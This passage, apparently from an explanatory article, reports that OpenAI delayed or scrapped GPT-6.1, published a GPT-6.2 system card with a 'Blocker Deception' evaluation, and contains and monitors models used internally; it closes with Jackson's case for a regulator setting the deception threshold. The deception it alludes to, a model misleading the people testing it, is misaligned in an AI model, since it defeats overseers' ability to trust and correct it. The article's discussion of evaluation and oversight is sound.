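The reports differ on whether the decision was final. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a delay, while CNA, citing the *Journal*, says OpenAI was scrapping the release. OpenAI then moved on to another version. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next models, which includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception".

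Withholding a model from release protects the public but not the company that built it, since staff may still use the model internally. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the system card, the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse before public release.

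Jackson approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies a threshold, but outsiders can't learn from it which situations the tests covered, how OpenAI measured deception or how much deception it would have accepted. A regulator would need all three to apply the same standard to another company's model.
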